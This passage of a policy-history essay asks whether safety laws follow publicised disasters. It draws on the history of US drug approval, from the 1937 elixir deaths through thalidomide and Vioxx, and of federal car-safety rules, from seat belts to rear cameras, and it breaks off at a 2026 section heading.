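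An incident can also speed up changes that it gave no reason to make and that don't improve safety. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US moved its Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that little about the attacks suggested major problems with emergency management that required this move. In Birkland's view, the new emphasis on terrorism significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, although the agency's decline had begun before the attacks.

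A policy community produces so many proposals that after almost any disaster, somebody can find an old document recommending the remedy. That document doesn't show that the remedy would have been adopted soon anyway. Before the Exxon Valdez spill, legislation had failed for fourteen years. If a bill had a constant 20% chance of passing each year, the probability of fourteen failures in a row would have been only about 4%. With a 5% chance, it would have been about 49%, but the average further wait would have been 20 years. The bill's chances may have been improving. Still, "it was coming anyway" could mean next year or a generation later, and the counterfactual test is mostly meant to measure that difference.

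The best reply is to use evidence recorded before the incident, such as sales trends, firms' production plans and votes on earlier bills. This evidence cannot settle what would have happened without the incident, but nobody can have adjusted it to fit the incident.

### Where the predictions differ

| Stage | Publicised harm drives safety | The incident is a trigger | Industry comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
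| Hazard known | Expert warnings have little effect | Experts turn their warnings into proposals | Firms learn of the hazard and start to remove it |
| Remedy invented | Serious work starts after the publicity | A working remedy or draft rule already exists | Firms develop the remedy to win buyers or avoid claims |
| First sold | Sales of remedies for hidden dangers mostly follow the scandal | Some firms may sell it early, but many do not | Sales begin before any scandal |
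| Widely adopted | Adoption jumps after the publicity | Adoption stays low until a window opens | Most new products have it before the law requires it |
| Required by law | The incident determines both the timing and the content | The incident determines the timing, and older drafts determine the content | The law copies existing practice and changes few products |

A law's wording might distinguish the tragedy account from the trigger view, but its date cannot, because the law follows an incident under both. If the main provisions match a bill that failed years earlier, specialists had worked out the remedy before the public took an interest. The most useful figure for testing the industry-first view is the share of new products that already had the safety measure the day before the incident.

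## Medicines and approval before sale

The best-known examples of safety laws that followed disasters concern medicines. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress first required proof that new drugs in general were safe. In 1962, after a sedative caused thousands of birth defects abroad, it also required proof that new drugs worked. Detailed records of how the 1938 law was drafted make it possible to separate what officials had already planned from what they added in response to the deaths.

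### The elixir of 1937

Doctors had for some time safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a liquid version came to be sold. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted one. The company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical that destroys the kidneys. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in early September Massengill began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

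Nobody had tested whether the mixture was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. A few simple experiments on animals would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, several of which had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

On 11 October the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the solvent, and the AMA issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. By then Massengill had sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal. The FDA made the company send a stronger message. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. One salesman in Texas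 told them where the bottles had gone only after the state authorities jailed him.

The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, puts the death toll at 107 and gives an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000.

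The FDA could seize the bottles only because of their name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so Massengill had broken the 1906 food and drug law by mislabelling it. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Massengill paid $26,000, the largest fine imposed under the 1906 law.

### What officials had prepared

The FDA had been trying to replace that law for more than four years. In early 1933 its chief, Walter Campbell, met with Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, to discuss a letter about lead arsenate residues on fruit. Campbell got permission at the meeting to draft a new act. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced the bill that June and later admitted he hadn't read all of it.

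The bill's opponents included makers of branded medicines, apple growers and newspapers that feared losing advertising. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939), a history by a law professor who helped draft the bill, follows it through five years of committees. The Senate passed a version in May 1935. The House passed another in June 1936, by 151 votes to 27, but then rejected a compromise that would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, and the House did nothing with it that year.

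Both chambers had voted for some version of the bill before anyone drank the elixir. Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some new law would pass, because even the industries thought one was inevitable and concentrated on weakening it.

Earlier injuries had not been enough to get the 1906 law replaced. The FDA had put together an exhibition of dangerous or useless products that were legal under that law, and a reporter nicknamed it the Chamber of Horrors. *Part II*, an official FDA history, records that the exhibits included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. Campbell also pointed to deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another recent drug. The elixir was unusual because it killed so many people in a few weeks and because a laboratory could quickly identify the cause.

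According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, medical journals had warned that doctors were using sulfanilamide widely without much research on its toxicity. In the summer of 1937 the FDA surveyed the manufacturers and drafted an outline for regulating the drug, but had not put the plan into effect by the autumn. The deaths came from the solvent rather than the drug the journals had warned about, so the plan might not have stopped Massengill unless it had covered everything mixed with sulfanilamide.

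### What the deaths added

The most important part of the 1938 Act, the requirement that new drugs be reviewed before sale, was missing from the bill until people died. The drafters had kept the existing system, in which the FDA mainly looked for violations after products were on sale. Cavers believed that a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run it. He thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of the earlier bills had become law.

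After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It barred companies from selling a drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe until the government had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed the bill without debate in May 1938, the House put a similar clause into the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, describes the Act as changing the FDA's job from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

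Without the deaths, the Act would probably have passed no more than a few years later, but approval before sale might have come decades later. Norway had already set up official registration of branded medicines under a 1928 law, so a country could adopt such a system without this particular disaster. But Britain had no general system for checking new drugs until 1963.

It is less clear how the deaths had this effect. The FDA's history credits a public outcry with reshaping the bill and driving it through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of the vote, thought that only a small fraction of the public knew about the new law, and complained that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years. Both accounts could be partly right, since people may have read about the dead children without hearing of the bill. But ordinary lobbying continued in 1938 almost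 as before. In March Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as the medicine makers wanted, and the apple growers won a new right to challenge regulations in court. The deaths seem to have overcome opposition to the one clause that would have stopped the elixir, and to have had much less influence on the rest of the bill.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* uses the 1938 Act to test the tragedy narrative. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the episode in a later book on the FDA. According to the political scientist Keith Whittington's account of that book in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, officials did a great deal to turn the poisonings into an argument for licensing. The press at first played the story down as one about black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. That changed when the Secretary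 of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. FDA staff took reporters along on the hunt for bottles, then argued that only government licensing could prevent a repeat.

This reading fits the timing of the new clause better than a spontaneous outcry does. It also means the law depended on an agency that already wanted more power and knew what to ask for. The same deaths might have led only to a ban on diethylene glycol if the regulator had had no such ambitions.

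### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American firm, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the US. Under the 1938 Act a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete, and each objection restarted the 60-day period. The Milbank Memorial Fund also credits her supervisors, who supported the refusals despite pressure from the company.

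In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that besides the thousands of birth defects abroad, there were stillbirths that nobody counted. The US had only 17 known cases, mostly because the drug never went on general sale. But Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called a trial.

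The case is good evidence that approval before sale can prevent a harm that nobody has yet identified. Kelsey did not need to know that thalidomide damaged embryos, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. But foresight was only part of the explanation. Kelsey asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy only after reading a British report, in early 1961, of nerve damage in people who had taken it for months. The delay also protected Americans partly because the drug was already on sale in other countries, where the birth defects appeared first. If every country had held thalidomide back for the same fourteen months and then approved it, the delay would not have uncovered the birth defects.

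The 1962 law was connected to its disaster in a different way from the 1938 Act. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug prices since 1959, and had a bill before Congress that would have shortened drug patents and required proof of efficacy. The bill was in trouble until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. Congress then dropped the measures on prices, kept the rule on efficacy and passed the bill without a dissenting vote. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so efficacy was never the issue.

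The trigger view fits this case closely, because a disaster abroad determined when the changes came, while most of their content came from an older draft about something else. Some of the changes addressed what had gone wrong. Doctors now had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs, with some exceptions, and the FDA gained control over trials. The FDA also had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the FDA did not object.

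### How approval works

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, which look for poisonous effects and suggest a safe first dose. It then tells the FDA that it plans to test the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop it. Trials follow in three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate.
- Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
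- Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

The company submits the trial results, and FDA staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. After a two-month check of the application, the agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or in six for a drug that could be a major improvement. Trials are too small to reveal many rare side effects, so monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Companies must report suspected harms, doctors and patients may report them, and the FDA searches insurance and hospital records for patterns.

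Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, stresses how rare it is for a regulator to have the power to block a product before sale. Most agencies can act only once people are using the product. A regulator with a veto needs fewer staff for the same influence, because companies have to bring their evidence to it. In 1937, when the FDA had no such veto, its staff had to search for Elixir Sulfanilamide in drugstores and, in one case, on a grave.

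Published estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Only part of this is a cost of regulation, because the estimates include spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, and companies would do some of the testing even if no law required it.

### Vaccines, devices, packaging and Vioxx

The US began controlling some medicines before sale decades before the 1938 Act. In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. The following year Congress passed the Biologics Act, which required manufacturers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a licence and accept inspections. *History of Federal Regulation* places it first in its list of drug laws. This precedent suggests that people in the 1930s could have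 imagined licensing other drugs. The main obstacle was unwillingness to extend licensing to a far larger industry.

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, went on sale in the United States in 1971 without official review, because medical devices did not need it. More than two million American women used it, and at least 18 died, mostly from infections during pregnancy. In 1976, Congress passed a law requiring approval before sale for the riskiest new devices. As in 1962, the scandal helped pass a plan that already existed. A government committee had recommended in 1970 that the FDA sort devices by risk and review the most dangerous ones, and the law largely followed this recommendation.

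The Tylenol poisonings come closest to fitting the view that tragedies drive safety. In the autumn of 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller on shop shelves around Chicago, and seven people died. Child-resistant caps did not protect them because those caps are designed only to keep young children from opening the bottle. By November, the FDA had required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without prescription, and Tylenol was returning to shops with three seals. Companies already knew how to make foil seals and plastic bands, but few had seen any reason to pay for them on painkillers. Tamper-resistant packaging went from rare to almost universal within about 18 months. Even with the seals, another woman died from poisoned Tylenol in 1986, after which the company stopped selling the capsules without prescription.

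Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, shows how long a warning can take to have an effect. The FDA approved it in 1999. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, but its maker, Merck, argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a new label warning, so it negotiated with Merck until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo also found more heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US, many of them fatal.

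Three years after Vioxx, Congress responded with the *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007*. It let the FDA order label changes and further studies after a drug was on sale, and told the agency to build a system for monitoring patient records. The House approved it by 405 votes to 7, according to the Congressional Record. Vioxx largely explains the new safety powers, but the law passed when it did because the fees that companies pay the FDA to review their drugs were about to expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*. The expiry date had been set years earlier, and without a renewal the agency would have lost a significant amount of its funding. The law renewed the fees, and President Bush signed it on 27 September, just before the fee programme ran out.

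### The five stages in medicines

| Stage | Proof of safety | Proof of efficacy | Tamper-evident packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known | Journals had reported that the solvent was toxic before 1937 | The AMA was already judging makers' claims in 1905 | Few companies treated poisoning in shops as a serious risk |
| Remedy invented | Animal tests existed long before 1937 | Modern controlled trials date from the 1940s | Foil seals and plastic bands existed before 1982 |
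| First used | Some companies tested their drugs voluntarily | Some companies ran controlled trials in the 1950s | Some foods and medicines already had seals |
| Widely adopted | After the 1938 Act | After the 1962 law | Within about 18 months of the poisonings |
| Required by law | 1938 | 1962 | 1982 |

The industry-first view fits medicines much less well than recent car equipment. In all three cases the technical remedy existed, but the industry as a whole did not adopt it until after a publicised harm, probably partly because patients cannot tell a tested drug from an untested one. The AMA had run a voluntary seal of approval since 1905 and kept drugs it thought unsafe out of its journal's advertising pages, but Massengill could sell the elixir without the seal.

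### The drugs that never arrived

The main criticism of approval before sale is that it causes harm by delaying useful drugs or making them too expensive to develop. The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential version of this argument in 1973. He used data from before 1963 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then projected how many drugs companies would have introduced if the 1962 law had not passed. He estimated about 40 a year, compared with the 16 or so that companies actually introduced.

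If the missing drugs had all been useless, patients would have lost nothing. Peltzman reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so if the law had kept out many bad ones, sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962 than before. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

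Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because scientists had already made the easier discoveries. FDA officials added that the number of important new drugs had held fairly steady. It is also hard to separate the effects of a law passed after a disaster from the effects of the disaster itself. Thalidomide frightened companies and doctors as well as legislators, so some of the decline might have happened without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the US with Britain, which had been through the thalidomide disaster but had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it. The comparison does not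 measure how many injuries the stricter rules prevented.

Hooper and Henderson argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that myths about the FDA's part in the thalidomide story led the agency to obstruct beneficial drugs for decades. The incentives they worry about are real. When an approved drug injures a child, the child and the cause can be identified, but a patient who dies waiting for an unapproved drug usually appears only in the statistics. If publicised harms drive safety rules, they will tend to push a regulator towards too much caution about new drugs.

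Patients sometimes create publicity for faster approval, as people with AIDS and cancer did with their campaigns. The FDA tends to move more quickly when Congress or the newspapers take an interest in a drug. Since 1992 the agency has also had deadlines for reviewing drugs, in return for fees from companies. Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter argued that Congress should pay for more reviewers instead of concentrating on speed.

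### Approval in 2025 and 2026

The 1938 Act, as amended, still governs American medicines. The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and slightly fewer in 2025, so the low numbers that worried Peltzman have not lasted.

Recent changes have mostly aimed to make the process faster. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many of them with computer models and human cells, starting with antibody drugs. In June 2025 it introduced vouchers for some companies, promising them a decision within one or two months. In early 2026 its leaders said that approval would normally require one main trial with supporting evidence, rather than the two trials the agency had traditionally expected. These changes came from years of argument by scientists, companies and patients about cost and delay, not from a single dramatic event.

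If companies test drugs less before sale, safety depends more on noticing harm afterwards. In August 2025 the FDA began publishing reports of suspected side effects daily instead of quarterly. But that spring the government had announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency. It said that drug reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs, but they rely on some of the staff who left. The current fee programme expires in September 2027, which gives Congress a date for reconsidering these powers even if no drug causes a scandal before then.

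## Cars, from seat belts to rear cameras

The seat belt, the most important safety device in cars, was on sale long before any federal law required it. In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin to hold both the chest and the hips. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. American carmakers already offered lap belts, and they made them standard in front seats in 1964, after several states had required them. But few people wore them. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies of all kinds saved only 115 lives in 1960 and 251 in 1965. Over those five years, deaths in cars and light trucks on US roads rose by 30%, to 36,518.

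### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 Act

In November 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes and chose not to. Its first chapter attacked the Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car. GM hired private detectives, who asked Nader's acquaintances about his private life. In March 1966 GM's president admitted this to a Senate subcommittee and apologised. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously that summer.

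The scandal revealed nothing new about cars, and some federal law was probably coming anyway. The subcommittee had begun its hearings on car safety before the book came out, and President Johnson had sent Congress a bill a few days before the story about the detectives broke. But Johnson's bill would have let the government wait to see whether the industry set adequate standards of its own, while the final Act ordered the government to set standards. As with the 1938 drug law, the publicity seems to have strengthened the law as well as sped up its passage.

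Mashaw and Harfst write that Congress wanted the new agency, which became NHTSA, to set performance standards for all new vehicles. Some of these were meant to force manufacturers to develop equipment they would not otherwise have pursued. Each standard had to be practicable and objective and meet a need for safety, with cost a secondary concern. Congress added the power to order recalls almost as an afterthought, because people already understood that faulty equipment caused very few crashes.

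### How NHTSA came to rely on recalls

Within twenty years recalls had become NHTSA's main activity, and it issued few important new standards. Mashaw and Harfst blame the courts first. NHTSA lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology would work. But manufacturers could sue before anyone had to comply with a rule, so that evidence could not exist if no manufacturer had a reason to build the equipment until the law required it.

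Truck brakes are the clearest example. In 1970 NHTSA announced that heavy vehicles would have to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels, and it expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes. The truck maker PACCAR and others sued, and in 1978 a court threw out the main requirements. One American supplier's output fell from about 180,000 antilock units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. Manufacturers elsewhere kept making antilock brakes, and by 1991 Europe and Australia had 2.4 million units in use, which gave NHTSA evidence to support a new rule. It required antilock brakes on heavy vehicles in 1995, and in 2009 it adopted roughly the stopping distance it had proposed in 1971.

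American truck makers were able to fit antilock brakes but mostly dropped them once the legal pressure went away, which counts against the view that industry acts first. The comparison with Europe doesn't show that an unregulated market would have done better, because by 1991 European law required antilock brakes on heavy trucks.

In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule on passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. The ruling left carmakers one option, an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned the interlock, along with any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, although supporters thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year.

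Courts made recalls much easier by requiring the government to show only that an important part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to explain the failure or prove that anyone had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. Yet the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 130 of the 5,471 crashes in a federal survey published in 2008, and recalls only fix defects, so they can't add airbags to cars built without them.

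Mashaw and Harfst conclude that American legal culture is suspicious of rules made in advance and comfortable with punishment or repair afterwards. If so, safety looks incident-driven partly because the law makes it easier to act after a failure. Other scholars, counting rules across many agencies, dispute that American rulemaking slowed in general, but the evidence of a slowdown at NHTSA is fairly strong. The agency's own review found that no major new standards for cars took effect between 1974 and 1986.

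### Airbags and the children they killed

NHTSA tried again in 1977 with a rule that let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. Manufacturers mostly planned to use automatic belts that people could unbuckle, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the rule on the grounds that people would unbuckle them. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because NHTSA had not explained why it could not require airbags instead.

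In 1984 the government responded by restoring the requirement, but promised to drop it if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws making people wear belts. Carmakers that wanted to avoid airbags therefore lobbied for belt laws. The states never met the condition, so the requirement stayed. But the new laws, which came out of a dispute about regulation rather than a disaster, produced the largest jump in lives saved in Kahane's figures.

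In 1991 Congress required airbags on the passenger side as well as the driver's. Carmakers already planned to install both in 90% of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. But most cars with airbags in 1991 had only the driver's, so there was little real-world experience with passenger airbags.

NHTSA and the industry had known for decades that airbags inflate with enough force to injure a small person sitting close to them. Experts advised keeping at least ten inches away, but children in the front seat, often unbelted, were regularly closer. Reports of deaths began to arrive by 1994. By the time of congressional hearings in 1997, NHTSA had linked airbags to the deaths of 52 people, including 32 infants and children. By 2000 its count had reached 158, including 92 children.

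Carmakers blamed the standard, which they said required airbags to be too powerful. NHTSA replied that firms had always been free to design gentler ones. Both had a point, since the standard allowed firms to protect children but did not test whether they had. Congress ordered a new rule in 1998, and NHTSA issued it in 2000, with tests that covered people of different sizes. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply fully.

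Airbags have saved far more people than they have killed. Kahane estimates that they saved 2,930 lives in 2012 alone. But engineers had described the danger airbags posed before it killed anybody, and the people responsible changed the rule only after dozens of children had died. The episode suggests that most of the work of preventing harm comes after a hazard is identified. It also made Congress warier of requiring new technology before there was much experience with it. Representative Billy Tauzin told a hearing that the country had to avoid "prematurely" forcing technology on people without understanding the consequences.

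### Eight rules that changed little

Between 2003 and 2013, NHTSA issued eight rules that the government classed as major. Congress had directly ordered seven of them, and the eighth, on truck brakes, was closely tied to another congressional order. NHTSA estimated that the eight together brought benefits of $11 billion to $19 billion a year. Mashaw and Harfst argue that these estimates are almost certainly far too high, because all eight rules largely required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting, had promised to fit or could easily fit with existing technology.

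In December 2003 carmakers publicly promised better protection in side crashes in all their vehicles by 2009. NHTSA proposed a similar requirement five months later. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to issue a rule, and it published the final version in 2007. The rule went further than the promise because it covered the front passenger as well as the driver, and the chest and abdomen as well as the head, although 38% of cars already had airbags protecting the chest and abdomen in 2002.

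Such rules appealed to NHTSA because a manufacturer cannot easily persuade a judge that a device is impracticable when it already sells cars with that device. They also benefited some buyers, because new safety equipment usually appears first in expensive cars and reaches cheap ones last.

### Stability control and the lives a rule can claim

Electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, accounted for more than half of the benefits claimed for the eight rules. NHTSA proposed to require it in September 2006 and issued the rule seven months later. By then 29% of 2006 models had it, and manufacturers planned to put it in 71% of 2011 models. About 98% of existing systems met the technical requirements.

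NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every car and light truck had it. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of these to its own rule, which would raise the share of vehicles with the system from 71% to 100%. This assumes that the share would have stayed at 71% without the rule, which Mashaw and Harfst think very unlikely. Ford had already announced that all its vehicles would have the system, and a firm that left out such a cheap and common device would have risked losing lawsuits. Extending the existing trend, they estimate that the industry would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without any rule.

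The table uses the slower end of that range, assuming the share would have kept rising by 8.4 percentage points a year, and compares this projection with the minimum the rule required.

| Model year | Share on the trend, without the rule | Minimum share under the rule | Difference, as a share of one year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54% | 55% | 1% |
| 2010 | 63% | 75% | 12% |
| 2011 | 71% | 95% | 24% |
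| 2012 | 79% | 100% | 21% |
| 2013 | 88% | 100% | 12% |
| 2014 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The differences add up to 74% of one year's sales. NHTSA assumed the rule would add the system to 29% of every year's sales, indefinitely. If adding it to 29% of one year's vehicles saves 1,547 to 2,534 lives over those vehicles' lifetimes, the rule saves roughly 3,900 to 6,400 lives in total under the straight-line trend. The total is about 2,000 to 3,200 if manufacturers would have reached 100% in 2012 anyway. Under NHTSA's assumption, it is 31,000 to 51,000 over twenty model years. All three estimates use the same technology and crash data, but they differ in how many vehicles would have had the system without the rule.

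However, the trend may not show what would have happened without the rule. Manufacturers gave NHTSA their plans while it was preparing the rule, after Congress had ordered one in 2005, so some of the planned increase may have been a response to the rule they expected. Mashaw and Harfst could not check this because NHTSA treats the plans as trade secrets.

Publicity also played some part in the spread of stability control. Mercedes-Benz introduced it on an expensive model in 1995. Two years later, a Swedish magazine overturned the company's new small car, the A-Class, in a test that imitated swerving around an elk, and Mercedes responded by making the system standard on that model. In the US, Saylor's *The Road to Transportation Justice* describes a 2003 Senate hearing that followed a scandal over tyres and rollovers. The head of NHTSA had just told reporters that he would not let his daughter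 drive a sport utility vehicle (SUV) "if it was the last one on earth". The industry-first view explains most of the adoption figures here, but buyers had heard a lot about rollovers by the time they were choosing cars with stability control.

### Tyre warnings and rear cameras

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off, many of them on the Ford Explorer, an SUV prone to rolling over. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress responded within three months of the recall by passing a law that, among other things, ordered NHTSA to require a warning light for low tyre pressure.

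NHTSA began studying warnings for low tyre pressure in the 1970s but dropped the idea in 1981, when it considered the available systems unreliable or too expensive. By 2000 the technology had improved and Toyota was fitting a simple version to some models. This fits the trigger view well, since the deaths determined when an existing remedy was adopted. The remedy was only loosely connected to what had gone wrong. Low pressure can overheat a tyre and make it more likely to fail, but a pressure warning does not correct a manufacturing defect.

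The evidence for tyre-pressure monitoring was also thin. NHTSA had no crash data linking low pressure to deaths and relied on a single university study. It estimated that sensors inside each tyre would save 124 lives a year. A cheaper system using the antilock brakes would save 79, but would miss about half of low-pressure cases. NHTSA at first let manufacturers choose between them. A court struck out the cheaper option in 2003 because Congress had asked for a system that could detect an underinflated tyre, and NHTSA reissued the rule without it in 2005.

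One child's death led to the rule on rear cameras. In 2002 a father on Long Island reversed over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, and then campaigned for a law to help drivers see behind their cars. Congress passed one in 2008, named after Cameron. NHTSA missed the original deadline for a rule and issued it in 2014, only after campaigners sued. All new cars had to comply from May 2018.

NHTSA expected the rear camera rule to save 13 to 15 lives a year, mostly those of children under five and adults over 70, at a total cost of $546 million to $620 million. Mashaw and Harfst put the net cost at $15.9 million to $26.3million per life saved, well above what NHTSA would normally accept. The equivalent figure for stability control, based on NHTSA's estimates, is under $1 million. The expected number of lives saved is small partly because many cars would have had a camera without the rule.

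The size of the problem doesn't easily explain this rule. Congress seems to have responded to a named victim, although the charity experiments give little reason to think that people respond specially to one. Mashaw and Harfst see the rule as part of a wider pattern. Five of the eight laws in which Congress ordered NHTSA to act between 1991 and 2012 were mainly about protecting particular vulnerable groups, almost regardless of cost or how many people were at risk.

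### People outside the car

Markets and scandals both did much less for people outside the vehicle. Witnesses at the 2003 Senate hearing said that rollovers of SUVs and pickup trucks, which mainly threaten the people inside, killed roughly 2,000 people a year, and that the damage these vehicles do to smaller cars killed roughly 2,000 more. In a head-on crash between a pickup and a car, the people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as those in the pickup.

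Congress ordered a rule on rollovers within about two years. To address the danger to smaller cars, NHTSA accepted a voluntary agreement from manufacturers to redesign their larger vehicles. An official evaluation later found that the redesign reduced deaths in the cars these vehicles hit by 8% on average, but that deaths in cars hit by pickups rose by 5%.

Saylor shows that by the mid-1970s NHTSA's researchers had identified both this danger and the danger that vehicle design poses to pedestrians. The agency repeatedly started work on rules and then postponed or abandoned them. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in the decade before 2019, when they passed 6,500. Saylor's explanation is that Congress and NHTSA have always thought of car safety as protection for the person who buys the car. That seems right, and it limits how far the industry-first view applies. Buyers will pay for stability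 control because it protects their own families, but hardly anyone pays extra for a bonnet that does less harm to pedestrians. Pedestrians also die one at a time, so their deaths rarely create the kind of event that leads Congress to pass a law.

### How much of the improvement came from the rules

Kahane's total of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012 rests on separate estimates for each technology. For example, if 1,000 unbelted drivers of 1960-design cars had died in frontal crashes with other vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts would then have cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags by another 25.3%, to 381, for a total of 619 lives saved.

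Mashaw and Harfst use the same study to argue that technology matters less than its total suggests. Deaths per 100 million miles travelled fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. Without any of the technologies, the rate would still have fallen to about 1.86, so 73% of the fall would have happened anyway. (Their article prints 1.96, but 1.86 fits NHTSA's totals.)

The remaining 27% understates how much technology could have done alone. If vehicles had improved as they did and everything else had stayed as it was in 1966, the rate would have fallen to about 2.0, which is 68% of the actual fall. The two shares, 73% and 68%, add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap. A better road and a seat belt can each prevent the same death, and we credit whichever one we count first.

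Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing when they compare one standard with another. They attribute about 25,370 of the lives saved in 2012 to equipment that standards required, and find that some 90% of these came from the standard on belts and airbags and six others that all date from before 1974. The study covers four of the eight major rules of 2003 to 2013. In almost every case, half of new vehicles already had the equipment before the rule took effect. As older vehicles are scrapped, the lives saved by voluntary equipment drop out of the count, and eventually every life saved is listed under a federal standard.

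The scandal of 1966 has a better claim to have saved lives than most of the later laws, because it led to the early standards. State laws share the credit, since seat belts had most of their effect only after states required people to wear them.

### Door handles and automatic braking in 2026

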